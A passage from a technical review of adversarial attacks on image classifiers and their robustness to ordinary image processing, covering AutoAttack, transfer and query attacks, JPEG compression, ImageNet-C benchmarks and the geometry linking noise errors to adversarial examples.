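The value is the correct class's lead over its best rival, negated and divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, it is −5/10 = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. It is positive only when the predicted label is wrong.

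AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss;
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the new loss, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches one of those nine classes;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and needs only the network's scores.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks have no settings for the user to adjust, so a defender can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings, whether deliberately or by accident.

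The variety matters because the attacks fail on different networks. One CIFAR-10 defence had an accuracy of 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% with the new loss. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, whereas Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. For 48 of 49 networks from published defences, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

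AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. Its combined attacks left the defence on which FAB failed with a robust accuracy of 18.50%, but Croce and colleagues lowered this to 7.40% just by running Square Attack from 30 random starts. They treat it as a warning sign when a gradient-free attack beats gradient-based ones, and they encourage adaptive attacks in such cases. Their leaderboard excludes defences that standard attacks cannot test reliably, such as those that make random choices or have zero gradients.

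The best CIFAR-10 result in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison was 59.53% robust accuracy, for a network with 89.69% clean accuracy and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The one ImageNet network they tested under an L-infinity budget had 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% robust accuracy, measured on 1,000 images with a smaller budget of 4/255. These figures should not be taken as current records, because RobustBench has since collected newer defences, which it tests at the same two budgets. A current claim should be checked against its leaderboard, along with the clean accuracy and the date.

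### Attacks without access to the weights

An attacker who can only submit images and read the scores can still estimate a gradient. In the worked example, raising one value at a time by 0.01 changes the score from 0.12 to 0.14, 0.11 and 0.15. Dividing the differences by 0.01 recovers the weights, 2, −1 and 3. This takes four queries, including the original. For a 224 by 224 photograph, it would take 150,529 queries for one gradient, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

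Practical query attacks need fewer queries. Uesato's method, described earlier, estimates the gradient by nudging all the values at once. Square Attack makes random changes to square regions of the image without estimating a gradient, and keeps each change only if it moves the scores towards an error. AutoAttack limits Square Attack to 5,000 queries per image.

How much an attack weakens without gradients depends on the network. On a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's paper, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 53.10%, compared with 44.04% for the full AutoAttack. On that paper's MNIST network, it was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks. Some services return only the winning label, which makes the search even harder because most small changes to the image leave that label unchanged.

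In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on their own model and submits the result to the target, so the search needs no queries to the target. An attacker without a similar model can send images to the target, record its answers and train a substitute to imitate them. Carlini and Wagner cite this method as a reason for studying white-box attacks even when real attackers lack the target's weights.

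In Szegedy's early tests on MNIST, perturbations computed for one small network caused an error rate of 20.3% on a slightly smaller one. Perturbations computed for the smaller network caused an error rate of only 6.6% on the larger one. Random noise with a larger average distortion caused no errors on either network.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether perturbations transfer to the CIFAR-10 network whose clean accuracy was 87.3%. The table shows its accuracy on images with perturbations computed on each of three models.

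| Attack | The network itself | A second network trained in the same way | A copy trained only on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | – |

Perturbations computed on the ordinarily trained copy had almost no effect, so a defence tested only with them would have looked nearly perfect. The bottom row also shows that the attack that does the most damage to its own model does not always transfer best. One plausible reason is that it fits the perturbation closely to details of the first model's decision boundary that the other network does not share.

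Carlini and Wagner increase the margin κ to help attacks transfer, since an image well beyond one model's decision boundary is more likely to be beyond a slightly different model's boundary too. They used this method to transfer attacks from an undefended network to a distilled one. Against Mądry's MNIST network, however, raising κ to 50 lowered accuracy on transferred attacks only from 97.0% to 96.4%.

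### Perturbations that survive further processing

A perturbation computed for one exact list of pixel values may not work after somebody prints the image, photographs it, rescales it or saves it as a JPEG, because each of these operations changes the values. The smallest perturbations are especially fragile because they leave the image just across the boundary. In the worked example, DeepFool's result scores about −0.002, and brightening all three values by 10% brings the score back up to about 0.10.

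Expectation over transformation deals with this by including the later processing in the search. The attacker lists the changes the image may undergo, with a probability for each, and solves

maximise E_T [ L(T(*x* + δ), *y*) ] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

T is a randomly chosen transformation, such as a particular rescaling, and E_T is the average over all possible choices of T. To estimate the gradient, the attacker draws several transformations, computes the gradient through each and averages the results. The rest of the attack can be ordinary PGD.

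Suppose the three-value image may pass through a blur that replaces each of the first two values with their average. The budget is now 0.035. The usual gradient-sign change gives (0.465, 0.535, 0.165) and a score of −0.09, which flips the label. But this change lowers the first value and raises the second by the same amount, so the blur returns both to 0.5. The score becomes 0.015, and the label returns to A.

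If the blur occurs three times out of four, the average gradient is (0.875, 0.125, 3). The second entry is now positive, so the attacker lowers all three values, to (0.465, 0.465, 0.165). This image scores −0.02 with or without the blur. The perturbation does less damage to the unprocessed image than one computed without the blur, but it works in both cases.

Compression makes optimisation harder because it rounds numbers. A tiny change before rounding usually makes no difference afterwards, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero. An attacker can get around this by running the real operation forwards and using a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient.

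The same averaging works against defences that make random choices. Croce and Hein, who credit the technique to Athalye and colleagues (2018), averaged 20 gradients at each step. Their attack reduced one defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. They left FAB out of these tests because its results lie so close to the boundary that a small random variation is likely to stop them from working. According to Croce and colleagues, averaging is not always enough, because randomness also makes the gradient estimates noisy, which can cause an attack to fail even when the network is still vulnerable.

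## How ordinary image processing perturbs an image

Between the camera and the classifier, a photograph passes through several pieces of hardware and software, and most of them introduce incidental perturbations.

### Noise at the sensor

Each cell of a camera sensor counts the photons (particles of light) that reach it during the exposure. Photons arrive at random, so two exposures of the same scene give different counts, an effect called shot noise. A cell that receives *N* photons on average is typically off by about √*N*. The error is about 100 photons, or 1%, in bright light with *N* = 10,000, and about 10 photons, or 10%, in a dim room with *N* = 100.

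The electronics add their own roughly Gaussian noise, which matters most when the light is weak. Single-bit errors can also give a pixel a value far from the correct one, and Hendrycks and Dietterich name them as a cause of impulse noise.

Most sensors measure only one colour per cell, through a red, green or blue filter, and the camera's software estimates the other two from neighbouring cells. The software then adjusts brightness and colour balance, removes some noise and usually sharpens the edges. Much of the image is therefore an estimate before it is compressed.

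### JPEG compression

JPEG makes files smaller by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss. The software first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel,

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,

and two colour channels, which record how far blue and red depart from that brightness. People see fine detail in brightness better than in colour, so the software often keeps only one value per colour channel for each 2 by 2 square of pixels. For a 224 by 224 photograph, this alone cuts 150,528 numbers to 75,264.

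Next, the software subtracts 128 from each value and cuts every channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values. It describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine chequerboard. The discrete cosine transform calculates how much of each pattern the block contains:

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i,j) cos[(2i+1)uπ/16] cos[(2j+1)vπ/16].

Here p(i,j) is the value in column *i* and row *j*, both counted from 0 to 7, and *u* and *v* set how finely the pattern varies across and down the block. C(0) is 1/√2 and every other C is 1. F(0,0) is eight times the block's average value. The transform loses no information, because the 64 coefficients determine the 64 pixel values exactly.

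The loss comes in the next step, quantisation. The software divides each coefficient by a step size *q* and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder later multiplies by *q* again:

F′ = *q* × round(F/*q*).

Dividing a coefficient of 37 by a step size of 16 gives 2.31, which rounds to 2, so the decoder recovers 32. With a step size of 80, the quotient is 0.46, which rounds to 0, and the pattern disappears from the block.

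Both step sizes occur in practice. In a widely used table for the brightness channel, the step for the pattern with *u* = 3 and *v* = 0, which looks like soft vertical stripes, is 16 at quality 50 and 80 at quality 10. At quality 50, a coefficient of 37 is rounded to 32, which changes the brightness of each pixel by less than one level on the 0–255 scale. At quality 10, it is rounded to zero, which changes some pixels by up to about 6 levels. Fine patterns usually have larger steps and smaller coefficients, so they disappear first.

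At quality 10, most coefficients in a typical block are rounded to zero, and the rounding errors add up. Each block keeps little more than its average tone and a few gentle gradients, and neighbouring blocks no longer match at their borders. The missing fine patterns leave ripples around sharp edges. This rounding can also erase a small optimised perturbation, so some defences compress images deliberately.

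The last step packs the whole numbers into a compact file without further loss. To display the picture, the decoder reverses the transform, converts the result back to red, green and blue, and rounds every value to a level from 0 to 255.

Websites often compress photographs that are already JPEGs. Saving again with the same settings changes little. If the first save uses a step of 16, a coefficient of 37 becomes 32, and a second save with that step leaves it at 32. Different settings can compound the error. If the first save uses a step of 14, 37 becomes 42, and a second save with a step of 16 turns 42 into 48. Cropping between saves has a similar effect. Unless the crop shifts the image by a multiple of eight pixels, the new blocks straddle the old ones, and the software rounds new coefficients.

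### Resizing, cropping and shifts of one pixel

Most classifiers need an input of fixed size, so software shrinks a phone photograph before the network processes it. The new pixels rarely line up with the old ones, so the software has to interpolate, or estimate values between the old pixels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest old pixel. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four closest. For example, a point a quarter of the way from a pixel of value 0 to one of value 100 gets 25.

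A large reduction requires smoothing as well as interpolation. When a photograph 3,000 pixels high shrinks to 224, each new pixel represents about 180 old ones, and an average of four ignores nearly all of them. Fine detail can then turn into a false pattern, an effect called aliasing. For example, if a row of thin stripes has the values 0, 255, 0, 255, and so on, keeping every second pixel gives solid black, or solid white if the stripes start one pixel later. Averaging neighbours before discarding pixels gives mid-grey in both cases. Some image libraries smooth this way by default and others don't, so the same file can reach the same network with different pixel values.

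Aliasing also happens inside networks. A convolutional network such as AlexNet slides small filters over the image, and some of its layers shrink the result. One common layer keeps the larger value from each pair of neighbours. Given the row 0, 0, 6, 6, 0, 0, it returns 0, 6, 0. If the input moves one pixel to the right, to 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 0, it returns 0, 6, 6. The bright band is now twice as wide in the output, which can change the label if the image was near a decision boundary. ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, halves the width of its input five times, so only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels line up with its coarsest grid. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and a shift of one pixel moves a column of pixels from every patch into the next.

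Cropping removes part of the scene and usually changes the scale of the rest. Trimming 10 pixels from each side of a 224 by 224 photograph removes 17% of its area. Stretching the remainder back to full size enlarges everything by about 10% and moves details near the border by up to 10 pixels. Many standard tests also crop images. For its ImageNet tests, *DINOv3* (2025), Meta's paper introducing the image network of that name, shrinks each photograph until its shorter side fits and keeps the central square. This crop removes a quarter of the area of a 4:3 photograph.

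### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

Researchers measure the effect of such changes by using software to apply them to labelled photographs. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write a change as P(x,k), where *x* is the image and *k* is a setting such as JPEG quality.

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

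- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption type has five severity levels, giving 75 altered versions of every photograph. Where possible, the software varies the corruption between images, for example by drawing a new fog cloud for each. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the "Gaussian noise" images contain some compression error.

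Pixelation simulates enlarging a low-resolution image, but none of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C is a crop or a shift. The companion set, ImageNet-P, contains short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame in one of ten ways, such as shifting one pixel at a time, rotating or changing scale.

For ImageNet-C, the basic quantity is E_{s,c}, a classifier's top-1 error on corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error of a classifier *f* compares its errors with AlexNet's:

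CE_c = (E_{1,c} + … + E_{5,c} of *f*) / (E_{1,c} + … + E_{5,c} of AlexNet).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is a model's error on each of the 15 corruption types divided by AlexNet's error on the same type, then averaged over the types. It is usually given as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

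A low mCE can simply reflect a classifier that is more accurate on everything. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error first:

Relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_{s,c} − E_clean) of *f* / Σ_s (E_{s,c} − E_clean) of AlexNet.

Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error from 44% on clean images to an average of 77%, and raises a newer network's error from 24% to 59%. The newer network's corruption error is 59/77, or 77%. Its relative corruption error is 35/33, or 106%, because its error rose by 35 percentage points and AlexNet's rose by 33.

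ImageNet-P measures instability instead of error. For *m* sequences of *n* frames each, the flip probability is

FP = 1/(m(n−1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ f(xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾) ],

where *i* runs over the sequences, *j* runs from 2 to *n*, and the bracketed term is 1 if the label differs from that of the previous frame and 0 otherwise. If the label changes three times in a sequence of 31 frames, the flip probability is 3/30, or 10%. For noise, whose frames have no natural order, the comparison is with the clean image instead. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate.

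### The first results

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) reported a clean error of 43.5% and an mCE of 100 for AlexNet, compared with 23.9% and 76.7 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's relative mCE was 105.0, so nearly all of its advantage on corrupted images came from its higher accuracy on clean images. Larger and more densely connected networks did better. For example, ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

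Some networks had particular trouble with compression and resizing. VGG-11, whose clean error was only 31.0%, did no better than AlexNet on JPEG images. SqueezeNet, a compact network, was slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean images but made about a third more errors on compressed ones.

Very small changes could also alter a network's label. When photographs changed scale gradually, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, or almost five times over 30 steps. Batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside a network, made VGG-19 more accurate on corrupted images but less stable on ImageNet-P.

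### Results for current models

Newer networks have improved on these scores. *DINOv3* reports an mCE of 19.6 for its own network, about a quarter of ResNet-50's. Three other recent networks in the same comparison, PEcore, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, score 22.7, 24.1 and 30.0. The researchers left each network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. Much of the improvement again coincides with higher accuracy in general, since all four classifiers have error rates of 10.7% to 12.7% on clean images.

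Scores are comparable only if the networks have not trained on the benchmark's own corruptions, and Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage such training. In *AR2*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) deliberately train on these corruptions, repairing a separate copy of a network for each of the 15 types. This cuts the mCE from 94.2 to 30.4 on a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, but the result is little evidence of how the network would handle an unfamiliar corruption.

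Liu, Jiang and colleagues measured how much ordinary editing lowers the ImageNet accuracy of two widely used networks. OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with text, fell from 68.4% to 65.1% under JPEG compression and to 59.0% under glass blur. A classifier built on Meta's DINOv2 fell from 86.6% to 84.6% under JPEG compression and to 82.9% under glass blur. These figures are averages over a range of settings chosen to resemble realistic editing, so they can't be converted into an mCE. They also found that editing changed the internal description of an image less in vision transformers than in convolutional networks of similar size. Larger CLIP networks were generally less stable than smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 network was more stable than the smaller one.

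Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, have a different pattern of weaknesses. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 models with publicly available weights on 49 types of image change in 133 settings. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require looking at the picture, the nine models in the main comparison answered between 85.3% and 90.7% correctly with clean images. Most mild changes lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, about nine of the 869 questions. The worst setting for each model lowered it by between 26 and 34 points.

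Most of the worst settings were resampling or geometric distortion. Noise and compression affected the models comparatively little, even when the damage was obvious to a person. A mild glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, whereas a severe loss of brightness lowered them by 1.6. Saxena and colleagues hypothesise that distortion rearranges the contents of the patches these models rely on, while noise and compression leave most of the layout intact, but they did not test this separately.

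Their results for flipped images need more caution. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and mirroring them lowered scores by 6.9, but the questions and answers stayed the same. Mirroring reverses text and swaps left and right, so some of the original answers may no longer be correct.

The paper also reports mCE, and the best model on MMBench scores 62.9. This score is not comparable with ImageNet-C scores, because 100 here represents the error level of Gemma-3-12B, a much better model than AlexNet, the ImageNet-C baseline.

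Multiple-choice tests can hide damage, because a model can often guess the answer from the wording. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions from academic subjects, removing the image altogether lowered the models' scores by only 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. Blurring the images therefore can't lower MMMU-Pro scores much. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) gives an example using photographs of birds. Under the strongest blur, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on InternVL3's image features fell from 69.4% to 40.0%, while InternVL3's own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the birds fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%.

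The tests in *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) included blur and cropping, which is not among the 49 changes in *VLM-RobustBench*. The four vision-language models tested had clean accuracies of 92.5% to 94.2%. Moderate blur lowered their accuracy gradually, but heavy blur and small crops caused it to collapse. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a small enough crop removes the evidence for the answer.

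### Do synthetic changes stand in for natural ones?

A classifier that copes with ImageNet-C's simulated fog may still fail on photographs taken in real fog, or on photographs collected differently. Taori, Dave and colleagues investigated this concern using 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They call a change synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images, and natural if it comes from using unmodified photographs from a new source. One natural test, ImageNetV2, is a new set of photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

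More accurate models do better on nearly every test, so Taori and colleagues first removed the effect of accuracy. They fitted a curve β that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the new test from its accuracy on the ordinary one, and defined effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is the accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ that on the new one. If models with 80% accuracy on ImageNet typically reach 68% on the new photographs, one that reaches 70% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

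Effective robustness to image corruptions only weakly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Several models did far better than expected on corrupted images but no better than expected on ImageNetV2's new photographs. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural tests, though not consistently.

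The result has limits, some of which Taori and colleagues point out. It is based on an average over many corruptions, and some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than others. But models trained on those corruptions did little better on the new photographs.

Training on synthetic changes can, however, help with some natural ones. Hendrycks and a different group of co-authors trained networks on synthetically transformed images and tested them on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's categories. Taori and colleagues calculated that the best of these networks had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. The highest figure on ImageNet-R, 29.1 points, belonged to a model trained on extra data.

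The 2020 study came before the networks that now score best. *DINOv3* reports results on both kinds of test, including ObjectNet, a natural test of everyday objects in varied scenes.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C | ImageNetV2 accuracy (%) | ObjectNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 | 81.4 | 79.0 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 22.7 | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 | 79.5 | 66.4 |
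| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 | 81.6 | 78.6 |

DINOv2 handles corruptions better than SigLIP 2, but its accuracy on ObjectNet is 12 points lower. Across all nine networks for which the paper gives both figures, though, a lower mCE tends to go with higher ObjectNet accuracy (a correlation of about −0.7). Leaving out the weakest network weakens the correlation to about −0.4, and neither correlation is adjusted for general accuracy, an adjustment that Taori and colleagues did make. The objection to using mCE as a measure of general reliability therefore still stands.

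The objection that a corruption is only simulated applies much less to compression and resizing. ImageNet-C's fog is an imitation, but its JPEG images have been through the same compression that a website or phone would apply. For these changes, the doubt is about how well the test matches actual use. ImageNet-C gives equal weight to five severities, regardless of which quality settings are common, and applies one main corruption at a time, whereas a photograph shared online may have been noisy, then cropped, shrunk and compressed twice.

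## Why a searched change does more than a random one of the same size

The coin-toss noise described earlier is exactly as large as an attack that moves every value by its full budget, but the attack usually changes the label and the noise usually doesn't. Most of this difference comes from how small effects add up.

### Adding up over the pixels

Take a linear score in which each of the *d* weights is either +*w* or −*w*. FGSM lowers every term by ε*w*, so the score falls by

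ε*w* × *d*.

With coin tosses, about half the terms fall and half rise. The average change in the score is zero, and its standard deviation is

ε*w* × √*d*.

The searched change therefore does √*d* times as much as a typical random one. The ratio is 2 for the four-pixel images described earlier, 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

With a ratio of 388, a random change is very unlikely to succeed. If the attack needs only a hundredth of its budget to reach the boundary, the boundary is 3.88 standard deviations away for coin tosses that use the whole budget, and about one try in 19,000 crosses it. If the attack needs a tenth, the boundary is 38.8 standard deviations away, and no feasible number of tries would be enough.

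Unequal weights reduce the advantage under an L-infinity budget. The ratio is then the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For the three-value classifier in the section on attacks, this is 6/√14 ≈ 1.6, slightly less than the √3 that equal weights would give. Under an L2 budget, the ratio is about √*d* whatever the weights are, because a random direction typically has 1/√*d* of its length along the best one.

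Fawzi and colleagues proved a version of this for all linear classifiers in 2015. They showed that the longest random noise that flips a label at most 1% of the time is between 0.31√*d* and 1.07√*d* times the average distance to the boundary. They also tested a linear classifier on handwritten 4s and 5s, scaled so that each image had an L2 norm of 1. The searched changes that flipped the label had an average length of 0.08, whereas the classifier withstood random noise of length 0.97, almost as long as the image itself.

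### Curved boundaries and partly random changes

The linear proof does not apply to deep networks, because their boundaries are curved. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the proof to boundaries that bend only slightly. They also studied "semi-random" noise, which is found by picking *m* directions at random and searching only among combinations of them. This confines the perturbation to a single random line when *m* = 1 and becomes an ordinary attack when *m* equals *d*, the number of input dimensions. They proved that the shortest successful perturbation among these combinations is about √(*d*/*m*) times as long as the shortest one overall.

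The proof assumes that the boundary between each pair of nearby classes is smooth and nearly flat. Its curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, from either side, where it bends most sharply. If *D* is the distance from the image to the boundary, the condition for two classes is

κ*D* ≤ 0.2*m* / (ζ*d*),

where ζ depends on *m* and on how often the result is allowed to fail. For a 224 by 224 photograph, a search in a random hundredth of the dimensions and a guarantee of 80%, ζ is about 1.1 and the ball's radius must be at least 550 times *D*. For a single random direction, ζ is about 1,087 and the radius must be over 800 million times *D*. The √*d* rule may well hold for boundaries that are more curved than this, but the theorem does not prove it.

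Experiments support the rule for partly random changes. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 images each, with *m* ranging from *d* down to *d*/100. The average length needed was always within 10% of the prediction. For VGG-19 on ImageNet, a search restricted to a random hundredth of the dimensions needed perturbations about 10.4 times as long as a full search, compared with a predicted 10 times.

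An attacker can therefore give up most of the freedom to choose a perturbation and still cause an error with a small one. In one demonstration, the perturbation consisted entirely of copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. A viewer could not tell the altered picture from the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple".

### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

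Random noise does cause errors when it is large enough. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue from four premises that, given those errors, we should expect adversarial examples.

1. A network that labels an image correctly still mislabels some noisy copies of it.
2. If the noise has standard deviation σ at each value, nearly all noisy copies lie about σ√*d* from the original.
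3. Near the image, the errors fill the region on the far side of a roughly flat boundary.
4. A flat boundary with even a small share of the noisy copies on its far side must pass very close to the original.

It follows that an error lies very close to the original image, where an attack can find it.

The fourth premise can be worked out exactly. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can carry the image across, and this part is a normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. A noisy copy is misclassified if this number exceeds the distance *D*. The error rate μ is therefore Φ(−*D*/σ), where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal number is below *t*, and

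*D* = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 away. In a 224 by 224 photograph, a typical noise vector has a length of 0.1 × 388 = 38.8, which is 167 times the distance to the boundary. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the image would move each value by only 0.15 of an 8-bit step.

Reducing the error rate moves the boundary away slowly. If only one noisy copy in a million is misclassified, *D* is still 0.48. Such low error rates are also hard to reach. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15. It correctly labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

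The third premise, that the boundary is roughly flat, has to be checked by measurement. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. They tested ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had learned from attacks recomputed during training. Most distances were close to the predicted 2.33σ. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

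The formula can fit an individual image less closely. When noise of σ = 0.08 was added to a panda photograph, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula puts the boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found it at 0.189. But an untargeted attack changed the label to "indri" (a kind of lemur) at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would be labelled "indri".

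Ford and colleagues also have a result that does not need the third premise. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a share μ of the noisy copies, less than half, is misclassified, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. With the figures above, that distance is 0.23. The five networks in the study were already close to this limit, so they would have to make fewer errors in noise for their noisy images to become much harder to attack.

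The theorem covers the noisy copies, not the clean image. A classifier could be correct everywhere within a distance of 30 from a photograph and wrong in scattered pockets beyond that. It would misclassify some copies with noise of length 38.8, and many noisy copies would be close to an error, but no small change to the original would cause one.

Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network is an exception to the third premise. It resists small attacks mainly by rounding each pixel to ink or no ink, which makes its boundary far from flat. Robustness to small attacks does not guarantee robustness to noise. Ford and colleagues found that the network labelled 78.2% of digits correctly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When random pixels turned black, it labelled 27.5% correctly, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network.

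The link between robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial changes is still useful for testing defences. Ford and colleagues examined several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had defeated, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Failing this simple test is a reason to doubt a defence, though passing it does not prove adversarial robustness.

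### Stable in noise but easy to attack

Oliver Sutton and his co-authors emphasise the opposite side of the same geometry in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance *D* from an image, and the noise is drawn evenly from a ball of radius *R* around it. They prove that the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

½ (1 − *D*²/*R*²)^(*d*/2).

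For fixed *D* and *R*, this falls exponentially as the number of pixel values grows. For a 224 by 224 photograph and noise ten times as long as the shortest attack, it is below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

They then show that a classifier can be accurate, stable in noise and easy to attack all at once. In their model, each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the boundary runs midway between the two centres. If the centres are 0.1 apart, the balls overlap almost completely. But in 150,528 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so almost every point is about 0.05 from the boundary and on the correct side. The formulas give the following results for evenly filled balls:

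- the classifier mislabels fewer than one point in 10⁸⁰;
- an attack of length 0.06 succeeds on more than 99.9% of points;
- a random change of length up to 2.5 succeeds less than once in four million tries.

Random tests fail to reveal the weakness because a small gap separates typical points from the boundary. In a variant where the two classes touch, random noise flips the same share of labels regardless of the number of dimensions.

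Sutton and his co-authors attacked each image and then tried 2,000 random changes up to ten times the size of the smallest successful attack. The attacks fooled a ResNet-50 network on 94.2% of ImageNet images, and the random changes fooled it on only 2.5% of those. The figures for VGG-19 were 97.1% and 1.4%.

Random changes fooled the networks more often on CIFAR-10, in tests with two classes at a time. They succeeded on 2.6% of the attackable images at five times the length of the attack, and on 40.6% at ten times. If the boundaries were flat and the attacks had found the shortest change that crosses them, the upper bound at ten times the length would be about one image in 5,000. So either the attacks often missed a shorter change or the boundaries bend towards the images.

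The two papers may seem to contradict each other, since one infers adversarial examples from errors in noise and the other finds almost no errors in noise. The main difference is the size of the noise. If an attack has a length of 0.23, noise ten times as long has a length of 2.3, or a standard deviation of only 0.006 per value. Ford's formula also predicts practically no errors at that level. Conversely, if the noise is fixed per pixel, *R* grows as σ√*d*, and Sutton's bound becomes approximately

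½ exp(−*D*²/2σ²),

which no longer depends on the number of pixels. For *D* = 0.23 and σ = 0.1 it allows an error rate of up to 3.3%, consistent with Ford's 1%. For the same reason, Sutton's warning that noise-based methods need exponentially many samples does not hold for fixed per-pixel noise, which is common in randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of an image.

Errors under large noise are therefore good evidence that a network can be attacked, provided its boundary is roughly flat, but the absence of such errors is only weak evidence that it can't be. Suppose a network labels 10,000 noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.1. Its true error rate is probably below 0.03%. On a flat boundary, this only implies that *D* is above 0.34, and a change of that length would still be invisible in a photograph.

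### Evidence from a narrowed network

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason why networks have directions that a search can exploit. Inside a network, each feature of an image corresponds to a direction in a space of internal values. A network often has more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Strengthening one feature therefore changes the network's readings of others. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so these changes stay small, but an attacker can combine features in ways that ordinary images never do.

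In small artificial networks with two internal dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. The researchers then took vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and passed their output through a bottleneck, a layer with fewer dimensions. They measured accuracy on clean images, on images with 15 types of corruption, and under a PGD attack with a budget of 2/255.

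| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |

Accuracy on corrupted images fell along with clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. Networks whose accuracy on corrupted images differed by 27 percentage points were almost equally easy to attack. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to attack isn't just a symptom of too little network capacity.

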